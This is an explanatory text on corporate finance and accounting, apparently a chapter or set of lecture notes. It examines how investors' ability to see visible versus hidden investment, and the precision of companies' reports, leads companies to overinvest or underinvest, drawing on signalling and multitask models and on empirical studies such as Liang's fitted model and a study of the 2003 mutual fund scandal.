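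Listed companies publish a great deal about their spending. If a company reported both its total investment and the visible part, anyone could find the hidden part by subtraction. For example, a company that invested $40 million in total and $25 million in machines must have invested the other $15 million in something else.

Chicago Booth's *The Observer Effect in Accounting* notes that outsiders can readily see a company's total cash outflows, but not how much is investment and how much is operating expense. Subtracting visible investment, such as machines, from the total therefore doesn't reveal hidden investment, because the remainder includes training, salaries, rent, advertising and everything else. Suppose the remainder is $1 billion and an analyst can estimate ordinary running costs to within 2%. The estimate could be about $20 million too high or too low, so a $10 million training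 programme could double or be cut entirely without the analyst noticing.

The same mixture leads investors to mistake hidden investment for weak business, as in Stein's model. Kanodia and Mukherji (1996), in *Real effects of separating investment and operating cash flows*, examined the extreme case, in which a company reports a single cash flow figure without separating out investment. They found that investment then has an informational cost as well as a real one, because of how share prices respond to the figure. Even a rough measure of the business's performance in the period reduced that cost, as did forecasts of the investment's return.

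Even an exact record of spending, such as a separate line for R&D, would not show precisely how much productive investment a company had made. Kanodia and colleagues distinguish N, the investment that turns out to be productive, from the amount spent on it, which also contains a random element. For example, two laboratories with the same budget may produce very different amounts of useful research.

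### Would it help to report the hidden part?

Kanodia and colleagues concluded that measuring and publishing N does not always improve matters, because accountants who try to separate intangible investment from other costs will misclassify some items. For example, part of the cost of installing a machine is training, and somebody has to decide which heading it belongs under. Such mistakes put errors in reported K as well as reported N. In the model, investors then ignore reported K and rely on what they expect the company to have invested.

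Publishing hidden investment (N) returns it and visible investment (K) to their first-best ratio, but both remain too low. How low depends mainly on how well this year's profit predicts next year's, because investment now affects the price only through profit. If the correlation between the two years' profits is 0.5, with a = h = 0.3 as before and profit reported accurately, publishing N raises it from 34% to 49% of its first-best level and cuts K from 84% to 49%.

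Whether that is a good exchange depends on the measure. Jiang ranks the two systems by output because both lead to underinvestment. By that standard, the company should leave N among its operating costs, since it produces 69% of first-best output that way and 65% if it reports N. But output is an incomplete standard because it ignores cost, and the balanced mix costs less. Long-run value, which subtracts the cost, is about 89% of first best when the company reports N and about 84% when it doesn't. At a correlation of 0.2, reporting N lowers value as well as output.

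According to Jiang's analysis, measuring intangibles is more likely to help when they matter more to profit, when accountants can measure them with little error, when spending on them is inherently unpredictable and when profits persist from year to year. These conditions are sensible, but the exact numbers are less reliable because investors stop using reported K however small its error, as they did in the single-project case.

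### When productivity is unknown too

The results so far assume that investors know θ. Jiang, Kanodia and Zhang (2023), in *Reporting of Investment Expenditure*, dropped that assumption and asked how companies should report investment when managers know more than investors about its future benefits. They found that companies should report investment separately from the cash flow of their ongoing operations when uncertainty about those benefits is below a threshold, and combine the two into one figure when it is above. Combining them deliberately turns visible investment into hidden investment. The threshold is lower when investors expect larger benefits, which they call surprising.

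Jiang's lecture attributes the difference from the 2004 model to signalling. A company can gain more by overinvesting when there is more uncertainty about θ, and mixing investment with other cash flows makes the signal harder to interpret. However, the paper concerns investment in general, not a company that makes both visible and hidden investments.

Adding unknown productivity to the K-and-N model takes only a few lines. (This is an extension of the 2004 model and not a result from either paper.) Let investors see K, but neither N nor θ, and suppose for simplicity that they learn nothing from this year's income. The manager still sets N = hQ. Guess that investors pay a fixed number of cents, m, for each dollar of K. An extra dollar of K then brings the manager aQ/K this year and m through the price, so he stops where aQ/K + m = 1. Investors pay the right amount if the price, mK, equals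 next year's profit, Q. Putting m = Q/K into the manager's condition gives

K = (1 + a) × Q

First-best K is 2aQ. Because a is less than one, visible investment is now always too high for the profit it produces. Hidden investment is still half of what it should be for that profit. The ratio K/N is (1 + a)/h.

The table compares the cases for a = h = 0.3, with θ just under 6.5, λ = 1 and all amounts in millions of dollars.

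| What investors know | K | N | Profit over two years | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, N and θ (first best) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| K and θ | 25.1 | 10.3 | 68.8 | 33.4 |
| K only | 69.0 | 15.9 | 106.2 | 21.2 |
| θ only | 5.3 | 5.3 | 35.4 | 24.7 |

When investors know only K, the company spends more than twice the first-best amount on the visible investment and about half the first-best amount on the hidden one. Its profit before the cost of investing is higher than at first best, so it looks successful, but it is worth little more than half of what it could be. If investors learned something from this year's income, the company would overspend less.

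Compared with the case in which investors know both K and θ, the company spends $43.9 million more on visible investment (K) and $5.6 million more on hidden investment (N). Signalling therefore raises hidden investment rather than crowding it out, but N's share of the total falls from 29% to 19% because K rises proportionally more.

### Complements and substitutes

Investment in training (N) rises with investment in machines (K) because the two are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable. The manager adds to N until the last dollar spent earns back a dollar this year. More machines raise that return, so he trains more people. With exponents of 0.3, a 10% increase in K raises N by about 4%.

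When visible and hidden investments are substitutes, more of one reduces the gain from the other. If a factory installs cameras that detect faulty parts, it gains less by training its inspectors, so a manager who buys more cameras will probably train fewer people. He would do this even with unlimited money, so the crowding out doesn't depend on a shared limit. A first-best company with the same cameras would also train fewer inspectors, so the reduction isn't necessarily a fault. It is a fault when the company has bought too many cameras to impress investors, or when outsiders overrate what the cameras can do.

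Substitution also reverses what investors infer about N. In the model of Kanodia and colleagues, investors who see more machines infer that the company has also invested more in training, which rewards it for buying machines. If cameras substitute for training, investors would take more cameras as a sign of less training. If investors also knew how productive the cameras were, that inference would make visible investment less attractive to the manager.

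Visible investment can reduce hidden investment even while making it more valuable, because both may need the same scarce resources. New machines, for example, may make training more valuable but occupy the only engineers who could teach it, so the company provides less training despite wanting more. Predicting how visible spending affects hidden spending therefore requires knowing how much each raises the value of the other and how scarce their shared inputs are, neither of which can be determined from the ratio of visible to hidden spending.

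### Measured and unmeasured work

A better-known theory, from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), explains crowding out differently. It considers an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

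The shared limit in this theory is the employee's attention. His personal cost depends on the total effort he puts into all his tasks, so an extra hour on one makes an hour on any other more burdensome. If the employer can measure one task accurately and the other not at all, the best reward for a unit of effort on the measured task is

B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained. Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth $10 and an hour on creative thinking $12. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking, the best reward is $4 an hour. If it takes a whole hour, the formula gives −$2, so the school should not reward test results at all. If the tasks are complements, and an extra hour on basic skills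 adds a quarter of an hour to creative thinking, the reward should be $13, more than the hour is worth in itself.

The formula depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will willingly do some unrewarded work, up to a point. In their most extreme result, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and time spent on one task takes time away from the others, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to neglect courtesy and detail entirely. The best contract is then a fixed price, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

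Fast-food chains are cited as evidence for the theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical restaurants owned by the chain typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. Under the theory, an employed manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term condition of a business that belonged to someone else. The contrast fits this explanation, but it only shows which contracts companies choose, not how much effort a bonus would have diverted.

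This mechanism differs from signalling in where the reward comes from. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer sets the reward for measured work and can lower it if the side effects are bad. In a signalling model, the reward arises from what investors infer, and no single investor or company can turn it off. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also pays for measured effort because it is useful, not for what it reveals about the employee. Their theory depends on tasks competing for attention, whereas signalling can raise visible spending even in a company with unlimited money and staff.

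The remedies differ as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest for a steadier wage. A company could likewise give its hidden investment to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on visible results. That would keep the team's attention on the hidden investment, but it wouldn't protect the team's budget, because a manager with a high λ would still decide how much the team could spend, and the share price still wouldn't reflect any extra spending.

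Signalling and limited attention can both distort investment in the same company. If investors take visible spending as a good sign and bid up the shares, a manager with a lot of stock about to vest has a strong incentive to spend visibly, much as if he were paid a bonus for one measured task. Because his attention is limited, he then neglects the work that investors can't see.

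## When does the overspending shrink, vanish or reverse?

In the production-line example, the best number of lines is ten. A manager who cares only about today's price (λ = 1) builds 15 when investors see the exact number and five when they ignore the accounts. Most real cases lie between these extremes, because investors can learn from a company's accounts roughly how much it has invested. Kanodia, Singh and Spero studied this middle case in 2005 and found that some imprecision in measuring investment can make a company more valuable.

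### Reports with errors

Suppose the company reports s = k + error, where k is the true number of lines and the error is random and averages zero. Investors know neither k nor θ. The reliability of the report, R, is the share of the variation in reported investment that reflects real investment:

R = variance of k / (variance of k + variance of the error)

Suppose also that productivity follows a bell curve around zero and that investors believe in the rule k = bθ. Their best estimate of k is then Rs. If R is 0.8, for example, they treat a report of ten lines as evidence of eight and put the other two down to error. Their best estimate of θ is Rs/b. Since the later return is γθk, they pay

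P = γR²s²/b + a constant

The constant allows for what investors still don't know about θ, and the report doesn't affect it. The manager can't control the error, so on average a little more investment raises the price at the rate 2γR²k/b. He stops where

θ − ck + 2γR²k/b = 0

If investors are right about the rule, k equals bθ, which gives

b = (1 + 2γR²)/c

This reduces to the earlier formula for visible investment when R = 1 and for hidden investment when R = 0. R is squared because investors shrink their estimates of both the number of lines and the productivity of each. First-best investment is (1 + γ)/c per unit of productivity, so investment matches this level when R² = 1/2, or R is about 0.71. The table continues the example with γ = 1, c = 2 and λ = 1.

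| Reliability R | R² | Lines per unit of productivity | Lines when θ = 10 | Value of the project ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 13.1 | 90.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 11.4 | 98.0 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 93.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 75 |

More exact reports help until R reaches 0.71 and do harm after that. Raising R from 0.8 to 1 adds 3.6 lines and costs the company $23 million. Investors' ignorance of θ gives the manager a reason to overspend, while their uncertainty about k makes the price respond less to what he builds and gives him a reason to underspend. An exact report removes the uncertainty about k, so nothing offsets the reason to overspend. Liang connects this to Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best, in which fixing only one of a market's two faults can make matters worse.

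For a manager who also cares about long-run value, the same steps give

b = [1 + γ + λγ(2R² − 1)]/c

The term with λ disappears when R² is a half. A company with such reports would invest the first-best amount however short-sighted its manager was. The errors in the reports would have to be large, though, with a standard deviation about 64% as large as real investment's, which is more than Liang estimates for US companies. According to Jiang, companies should tolerate larger errors when investors know less about productivity, when more of the return arrives later and when investment is cheap. In all three cases real investment varies more, so it takes a larger error to bring R² down to a half.

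The exact cure also requires productivity to average zero, an awkward assumption because half of all companies would then have negative productivity and investment. If the average is 10 instead, every company builds a fixed number of lines beyond what the rule gives, because investors give any reported line some credit for average productivity. With R = 0.4, a company of average productivity returns to ten lines, but one with θ = 15 builds 13.3 lines when 15 are best, and one with θ = 5 builds 6.7 when five are best. No single level of reliability is right for every company, although the errors still reduce the average waste.

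### One set of accounts, several outcomes

The same accounting errors can lead to quite different amounts of investment, because R depends partly on what companies do. If investors trust the reports, companies vary their investment strongly with productivity. The errors are then small compared with the real differences in investment, so investors are right to trust the reports. Companies vary their investment less if investors largely ignore the reports, and because errors then make up more of what the reports show, investors are right to largely ignore them.

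If γ = 4 and c = 5, first-best investment is still one line per unit of productivity. If the error's standard deviation is also 0.6 times that of productivity, the formulas have three solutions. Companies may build 0.22, 0.60 or 1.27 lines per unit of productivity, and their projects are worth 40%, 84% or 93% of the first-best value, respectively. This version of the model can have more than one outcome only if γ is above 2, so the main example has just one for each size of error. When several outcomes are possible, the accuracy of the accounts alone doesn't show whether companies overinvest or underinvest.

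Some owners lose from less exact reports. Suppose productivity again averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. With R = 0.71, the company with θ = 10 builds ten lines, breaks even before the sale and sells for $62.5 million on average, because investors attribute part of its high report to error. With exact reports, its shareholder would have kept $75 million despite the overspending. Companies as a whole are worth more with the errors, but the owners of the best ones would prefer exact reports. In slides on the model, Gee asks whether investors ever argue against better measurement for reasons other than protecting an information advantage. Clear examples would be good evidence for the theory.

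Imprecise measurement is not useful in general, either. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, considers managers who can withhold unfavourable measurements. Less precise measurement can reduce withholding, but it never raises the company's value unless the company has some further problem.

### More precise earnings, less hidden investment

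*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) examines what happens when earnings reports become more precise. In its model, a good company can invest in something intangible, such as staff training, which raises its long-run value but makes low earnings more likely this year. A bad company always has low earnings. When investors see low earnings, they can't tell whether the company is bad or is a good one that has invested, and nobody can credibly report a benefit that hasn't arrived yet.

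Let x be the fraction of the available money that the good company invests. Its chance of low earnings is x². The accounts reveal true earnings with probability q and otherwise tell investors nothing. If G is the value that full investment would add, and D is the difference in value between the existing assets of a good company and a bad one, the manager stops where

(1 − λ)G = λq × x(D + xG)/(1 + x²)

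The left-hand side is the long-run gain from investing a little more, weighted by how much the manager cares about it. The right-hand side is the harm to today's price, because investing more makes low earnings more likely, and low earnings make the company look like a bad one.

Better information about earnings makes the share price more accurate but the company less valuable, because the manager invests less. Suppose G and D are both $10 million and λ is two thirds. The manager invests all the money if the accounts reveal earnings no more than half the time, 56% if they reveal earnings three quarters of the time, and 41% if they always do.

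In this model, more precise earnings reports make it cheaper for a company to raise money. Someone who buys newly issued shares may have to sell them early to a better-informed trader, and will demand a larger stake to make up for that risk. More precise reports reduce the risk. Edmans and colleagues found that companies with poor investment opportunities should report precisely because they have few good investments to lose, and so should companies with excellent opportunities, because their managers invest fully anyway. Companies in between do better with vague reports.

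Those companies may find it hard to stay vague. A manager who has invested and been lucky will want to publish his high earnings, so investors take silence to mean that earnings are low. Every manager then reports precisely, and investment falls. Edmans and colleagues suggest that a government could help by limiting how much companies disclose, the opposite of what regulators usually try to do. Some companies have resisted on their own. Porsche, for example, lost its place in a German share index in 2001 because it refused to publish quarterly reports, which it said encouraged short-sightedness.

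Kanodia and Sapra seem to take a different view of earnings. In an article on their work, Chicago Booth reports that investors' inferences from earnings tend to improve a company's investment, while their inferences from net cash flow make it worse. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because earnings are a better guide than cash flow when accountants record an investment as an asset and spread its cost over several years. In the model of Edmans and colleagues, training is expensed immediately, so it lowers earnings just as it lowers cash flow.

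Edmans and colleagues also apply their model to spending whose amount investors can see but whose quality they can't judge, including capital expenditure. This is a stretch because total spending in their model looks the same whether the manager invests well or badly, so investors have no reason to treat high spending as good news. The model can explain why a manager builds the wrong factory, but not why he builds one that is too large.

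### Fixing the amount in advance

If overspending comes from what investors infer from spending, a company could prevent it by committing to a spending level before the manager learns θ. Suppose it commits to ten production lines. Investors then learn nothing about θ from the number of lines, so the manager has no reason to add more. But the company will also build ten lines when five or 15 would be best.

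Fixing the amount at the best level for an average project is worthwhile only if productivity doesn't vary too much. In the main example with λ = 1, signalling wastes a quarter of each project's value, so a fixed amount does better if the standard deviation of productivity is less than about 58% of its mean. At λ = 0.5, signalling wastes only about 6%, so the limit falls to 26%.

*Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices* (Almazan, Chen and Titman, 2010) works out this choice for a different audience, a company's own employees. The head of the company knows whether its prospects are ordinary or good, and employees work harder if they think the prospects are good. A large investment encourages them, so the head of a company with good prospects may invest too much to convince them. This happens even with λ = 0, because the extra effort raises long-run value. An unlisted company could therefore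 overspend too, and paying its managers for long-run results wouldn't prevent it.

In this model, if capital and effort are 15% more productive in a good company than in an ordinary one, the good company invests about 30% more than it would if employees knew which kind of company it was. This is close to the worst case. The overspending vanishes once the productivity difference reaches about 84%, because the good company's ideal investment is then so large that an ordinary company would lose by copying it.

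Almazan and colleagues compare signalling with a fixed investment. If half of all companies are good and their productivity differs from the rest by 15%, signalling preserves about 94% of the value that companies would have if employees were fully informed, and a fixed investment preserves 97%. If the difference is 50%, signalling preserves 98% and a fixed investment only 81%. Companies therefore do better to fix investment when their prospects are likely to be similar and to leave it flexible when they may differ widely.

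An upper limit on spending can work like a fixed amount. The good company would like to exceed the limit, and the ordinary one spends up to it to avoid revealing that it is ordinary. Almazan and colleagues point to a 1986 study by Ross, in which six of 12 companies used fixed capital budgets. These budgets fit the theory, but a company might also use them to restrain managers who simply like to spend.

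A board can reduce overspending without setting the amount itself. It can require each investment to earn more than the money costs, or it can borrow, so that lenders share the gains from extra spending and shareholders find it less attractive. Either method makes the ordinary company invest too little, but using a little of either does more good than harm. A required return that rises with the size of the project removes the distortion completely in the model, but in practice a chief executive could evade it by splitting a large project into several small ones.

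### When investment cannot signal

A high λ strengthens the wish to impress investors, but it can also make investment useless for that purpose. Spiegel and Wilkie (1996), in *Investment in a New Technology as a Signal of Firm Value*, studied a company with regulated prices, such as a telephone company. The company learns whether future demand for a new service will be high or low and decides how much to invest. Investors see how much it invests and then value the company. Demand then becomes known, and the regulator sets the price of the service.

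None of the return arrives before investors value the company, so if λ = 1, they learn nothing from the amount invested, as with production lines that earn nothing before the sale. Spiegel and Wilkie found that investment is more likely to signal high demand when managers are not too myopic, demand could vary widely, the regulator is lenient and the company could recover much of its investment by using the assets for something else. If these conditions fail, companies invest the same amount whatever demand they expect. A company that expects high demand then invests less than it would if investors knew the truth, so the distortion reverses. The result depends partly on how Spiegel and Wilkie choose among possible outcomes. Broadly, they reject costly signalling when the companies that signal would do better if everyone invested the same amount.

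The regulator can also cause the company to invest too little, because once the network is built, the regulator can set a price that ignores any cost the company can no longer recover. Suppose the regulator leaves the company half of the gain from the service, and the network has no other use. The company then stops investing once another dollar would add less than $2 to the value of the service to customers, even though the spending is justified if it adds at least $1. Signalling can push investment back up towards the right level, so spending more than would maximize the company's own profit may be good for its customers.

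Spiegel and Wilkie's model also suggests a test. Where investment works as a signal, a company's market value should rise with its investment but have no correlation with later demand. Where investment doesn't work as a signal, market value should rise with later demand but have no correlation with investment.

### Would owners pay managers this way?

Owners decide how to pay their managers, so it seems odd that they would reward a high current price if this led to waste. In the production-line example, an owner could get $100 million instead of $75 million by publicly giving the manager a contract with λ = 0, for instance by paying him in shares that he can't sell until the later return has arrived. Investors know that such a manager builds the first-best number of lines, so when they see ten lines they infer that θ is 10 and pay $100 million.

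This works only if investors can see the contract and trust it to last. Once they take ten lines to mean that θ is 10, an owner about to sell would gain by secretly telling the manager to build more. Investors who suspect this will go back to discounting what they see. A published long vesting period is hard to undo in secret, but investors can't see what the largest shareholder tells the manager in private.

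Some shareholders may want a high λ. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termism* (Piccolo, 2018) describes a 2006 model by Bolton and colleagues in which shareholders reward short-term performance because they hope to sell to investors who are too optimistic. Piccolo's own model does not assume such buyers. In it, shareholders choose both the manager's contract and the kind of project. The long-term project returns more, but luck has more time to affect its result. A manager who dislikes risk therefore demands higher pay if his reward depends on that result.

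A share price that reflected the project's prospects early would make this reward less risky. But traders study long-term projects only if they expect the company to undertake one. If they expect a short-term project, they study this year's earnings, so the share price reflects little about long-term prospects. Shareholders then find the short-term project cheaper to reward, and the company undertakes it, as traders expected. A company can therefore remain short-sighted even though its shareholders are free to write any contract they like.

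Piccolo attributes the problem to the difficulty of motivating the manager, not to the stock market. An informative share price makes motivating the manager easier. Every company that chooses a long-term project when the contract excludes the share price still chooses one when the contract includes it, and some companies switch from a short-term project to a long-term one. A large outside shareholder can also help, since he gains from the company's long-run value and so has more reason to study it.

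Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2020), in *Agency conflicts and short- versus long-termism in corporate policies*, found that overinvestment can occur even under the best available contract. In their model, a manager controls current earnings through short-term investment and growth through long-term investment, and the contract can lead him to invest more than the first-best amount in either.

So contracts that owners choose freely don't guarantee first-best investment. But in both models the distortion comes from a conflict between owners and managers, not from investors who treat visible spending as a sign of productivity, so the models only indirectly support the claim that overspending survives as a signal. The objection is strongest for a company whose owners plan to hold their shares and can bind themselves publicly, and much weaker for one whose owners want to sell soon.

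### Large companies and small ones

Investors may also doubt the reports themselves. In *The Ambiguity of Earnings Announcements*, Budanova, Cianciaruso and Marinovic (2021) assume that investors don't know how productive a company is or how easily its managers could misreport its results. They also assume that investors are averse to ambiguity, meaning risks whose odds investors can't judge.

In this model, large companies overinvest to signal that they are productive, while small ones underinvest to signal that their reporting systems are not weak. Overinvestment can get worse when investors are less uncertain about how weak these systems are, because managers then misreport more aggressively and companies invest more.

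In the model of Kanodia, Singh and Spero, the upward and downward pressures act on the same company and can cancel out, leaving it with the right amount of investment. Here, they dominate in different companies, so they don't cancel out within each company. If a large company spends $20 million too much and a small one spends $20 million too little, both lose value even though their total spending is right. A researcher who looked only at average investment would find no distortion.

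## Do ordinary companies overspend on what outsiders can see?

Evidence that ordinary companies overspend to impress investors is thin, partly because overspending has several other possible causes. Managers may enjoy running a bigger business (economists call this empire building), or they may expect too much of their own plans. Barzuza and Talley (2019), in *Long-Term Bias*, argue that managers are especially prone to overrate long-term projects. Suppose a short-term project will pay either 200 or 320 and a long-term project either nothing or 500, each with even odds. The short-term project is better because it pays 260 on average, while the long-term one pays 250. But a manager who puts the odds of success at 60% values them at 272 and 300, and chooses the long-term one. Optimism adds 12 to the value of the short-term project and 50 to that of the long-term one because the long-term project's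 possible payoffs are further apart.

One of their cases is Navistar, a US truck maker. Its chief executive, Dan Ustian, was so committed to an unproven technology for meeting new emissions standards that he made no backup plan. He dismissed employees who doubted it and blamed the company's low share price on short-sighted investors. A manager spending to raise the share price would be unlikely to ignore a low one.

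Barzuza and Talley also discuss an objection to empire building as a general explanation. Executives' pay now depends heavily on their company's performance, so they lose money if expansion lowers the company's value. The objection doesn't apply to overconfident managers, who expect their projects to succeed and may invest even more if they own more shares. Making executives wait longer for their shares should therefore reduce overspending by managers who are signalling, but not by those who are overconfident.

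The need for outside money offers another way to tell them apart. Barzuza and Talley cite work by Malmendier and Tate, who found that overconfident chief executives overinvest when their company has plenty of cash and cut back when they have to raise money outside. Signalling suggests the opposite, because a company that is about to issue shares has more reason to care about their price. (It may also have less money to spend, so the test isn't a clean one.)

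Investors can cause overspending too. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, tested whether managers invest more when investors are too optimistic about their company. They found that companies with unusually high investment went on to have low share returns, as expected if investors had paid too much. Signalling alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because investors who read a signal correctly pay a fair price.

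Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, in *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies*, showed that prices can be too high even if every investor is rational. Prices swing too much when investors have different information and random trading also moves prices. If a project's surprises are mostly good, the overshooting after good news outweighs the undershooting after bad news, so the average price is too high. Managers who care about that price then overinvest in projects with a large upside.

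| Cause of overspending | Does it need a high λ? | Do outsiders have to see the spending? | Later share returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Yes | Yes | Normal |
| Empire building | No | No | Normal if investors allow for it |
| Excessive faith in long-term projects | No | No | Normal if investors allow for it |
| Pleasing overoptimistic investors | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Overpriced upside risk | Yes | Yes | Low |

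A convincing test of signalling would therefore have to show that overspending rises with λ, that it depends on what outsiders can see, and that the shares don't do badly afterwards.

### A model fitted to US companies

Liang tried to measure overinvestment directly by fitting the production-line model with noisy reports to data on US listed companies from 1986 to 2015. Her sample excludes financial and regulated companies and contains 40,469 company-years for capital expenditure and 25,403 for R&D. She divided capital expenditure by the company's property and equipment, and R&D by its sales, then took logarithms and subtracted each company's average and the average for each year. The result shows how far a company's spending in a given year departed from its usual level.

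The model has five unknowns: how much productivity (θ) varies, how large the later return is (γ), how fast costs rise (c), how large the errors in reported investment are, and how noisy earnings are. For each possible set of values, Liang simulated companies that follow the model and calculated seven statistics, including the variances of investment, earnings and share returns. She kept the values whose statistics came closest to those of actual companies. The method could also have found underinvestment, because companies in the model underinvest if the reliability of their reports (R) is below 0.71. Her estimates imply an R of about 0.82 for capital expenditure and 0.97 for R&D, which points to overinvestment in both.

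| Investment per unit of productivity | Capital expenditure | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Investors know productivity and ignore the reports | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| First best | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Estimated actual investment | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Exact reports, productivity unknown | 1.47 | 1.03 |

Actual investment is about 23% above first best for capital expenditure and 77% above it for R&D. Errors in the accounts remove about two thirds of the excess that exact reports would produce for capital expenditure, and about a tenth for R&D. Liang reports the reductions in overinvestment as 28.6% and 4.9%, but those percentages measure the fall in total investment (for capital expenditure, from 1.47 under exact reports to 1.05).

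In this model, the loss of value rises with the square of the excess investment. The estimated loss is only about 5% of the first-best value for capital projects, but nearly 60% for R&D. The R&D estimate is hard to believe, and it also rests on weaker data. Liang left out the roughly 42% of observations that have no R&D figure, though some of these companies probably do research, since 9.5% of the missing cases have patents. As she points out, leaving them out makes R&D reports look more exact than they are, which in the model means more overinvestment. When she replaced the missing figures with zeros, the errors became too large for the model to fit.

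According to the model, companies also report R&D more precisely than capital expenditure. Liang's explanation is that accountants have to judge which costs belong to a new asset, while they deduct R&D from profit at once. But companies can also mix R&D with other expenses. Aghamolla and colleagues note that Ford, for example, includes most of its R&D in its cost of sales.

The model leaves out optimism and empire building, so any overspending they cause would be counted as signalling. It also assumes that every shareholder sells after one period (λ = 1). With λ at 0.2 and the other estimates and R unchanged, the excess would be about 5% for capital expenditure and 15% for R&D. Liang estimated the two kinds of investment separately, so her results can't show whether heavy spending on one affects the other.

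Subtracting each company's average also makes it impossible to tell whether its usual spending is too high. A company that spent twice the right amount every year would look normal in these data. The estimates mean only that capital expenditure moves too much, rising 23% too far above its usual level when productivity is high and falling 23% too far below it when productivity is low.

The subtraction also gives the model an odd account of share prices. Price depends on the square of reported investment, so investors in the fitted model reward spending that is well below normal as much as spending that is equally far above it. In the actual data, the correlation between share returns and investment is close to zero. The model fits this easily because of the symmetry, but it is not what one would expect if investors usually treated extra spending as good news. (They may have known about much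 of the spending in advance, in which case the price would have moved earlier.)

The model also fits poorly on the relationship between capital expenditure and earnings. Companies with higher capital expenditure had higher earnings, whereas the model predicts a very weak negative relationship. Liang attributes the difference to her assumption that a company's productivity this year does not help predict its productivity next year. In reality, good years tend to follow good years, and past investments are still paying off when the company makes new ones.

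Liang concludes that less precise reports would bring investment back to first best. The errors in the reports would have to grow by about a tenth for capital expenditure and roughly double for R&D. But her published estimates imply that an accounting regulator who slightly overshot the target could turn mild overinvestment into severe underinvestment. At the error that is supposed to produce first-best capital expenditure, the model has two other solutions, in which companies invest about 37% or 67% of the first-best amount. If the error were about 2% larger still, only a solution near 35% would remain. Liang doesn't report this calculation, but it follows from putting her estimates into the model's equation.

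Other research gives some reason to doubt that clearer information would make overspending worse. Liang reports that Biddle, Hilary and Verdi (2009) found less overinvestment and less underinvestment when the gap between what managers and investors knew narrowed. Better information about productivity would have this effect in the signalling model too, so the finding counts against Liang's advice only if the improvement was mainly in reports of how much companies had invested.

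She suggests a better test. International accounting standards led UK companies to record development spending as an asset, which gives investors a more precise measure of productive R&D. If companies overspend to signal, those with a high λ should have raised their development spending after the change. Overconfident managers would have had no reason to respond, since their confidence in a project doesn't depend on how accountants classify it.

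### What share-price reactions can show

McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, found that industrial companies' shares rose when the companies announced increases in planned capital expenditure and fell when they announced cuts. Public utilities' shares hardly reacted. If industrial companies were mostly building empires, their shares should have fallen when they announced higher spending, so the result is evidence against empire building as the usual motive.

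Stein argued that companies could be underinvesting even if their shares rise when they announce investments. Such a rise looks like evidence against short-termism, since it seems to give managers who want a higher share price every reason to invest. But a company could lift its share price by announcing a new factory and still spend too little on what investors can't see.

The rise also doesn't prove overinvestment, because an announcement can reveal good prospects whether or not the company overinvests. In the production-line example, suppose investors learn that a company's productivity θ is 10 when they had thought it was 8. If companies invest the first-best amount, the value of the project rises from $64 million to $100 million. It rises from $48 million to $75 million both if they overinvest, as in the visible case with λ = 1, and if they invest only half the first-best amount, as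 in the hidden case. Someone who saw the shares gain $27 million couldn't tell whether the company was building too many lines or too few.

### Companies that cut spending to look strong

Aghamolla and colleagues' study of the 2003 mutual fund scandal, which covered 81,574 company-quarters from 2000 to 2006, shows that investors sometimes reward companies for cutting R&D. Among companies in which the tainted funds held relatively large stakes, some cut R&D and either met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent a share. Their share returns over the three days around the earnings announcement were about 0.9 percentage points higher, after allowing for the size of the earnings surprise.

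Several details support the claim that these managers knew their companies were healthy. The companies' officers and directors bought more shares than those of similar companies that missed their forecasts. The companies spent less on R&D than those similar companies for two quarters, but over the next ten they caught up and then spent more. Companies that beat the forecast by more than three cents generally hadn't cut R&D to do so, presumably because their earnings were already good enough to reassure investors. Stein's model doesn't explain this last pattern, because the managers in it know no more than investors about how long a change in earnings will last.

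The tainted funds had a surprisingly large effect on R&D cuts, given that they held only about 0.1% of the average company's shares over the whole period (counting their holdings as zero before the scandal). But Aghamolla and colleagues point out that the average holding was worth about five days' trading, enough for forced sales to push the price down.

The study's model assumes that investors see only earnings, so it predicts underinvestment in R&D. This is compatible with the idea that investors read spending as good news, because that idea applies to spending they can see. The evidence fits the model's assumption less well, because the R&D figures come from published accounts, which investors can read. When a company both met its forecast and cut R&D, investors also reacted more favourably than its earnings alone would explain, so some of them had probably noticed the cut and approved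 of it.

Investors seem to have approved of companies meeting the forecast while cutting R&D only in unusual circumstances, when a company's share price had fallen because its shareholders needed cash. Investors reacted worse when companies with little or no exposure to the tainted funds met the forecast and cut R&D. That is closer to the overinvestment theory, which requires investors to take lower spending as a bad sign in ordinary times. But the study gives no direct evidence that companies respond by spending too much.

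### When investors find out too late

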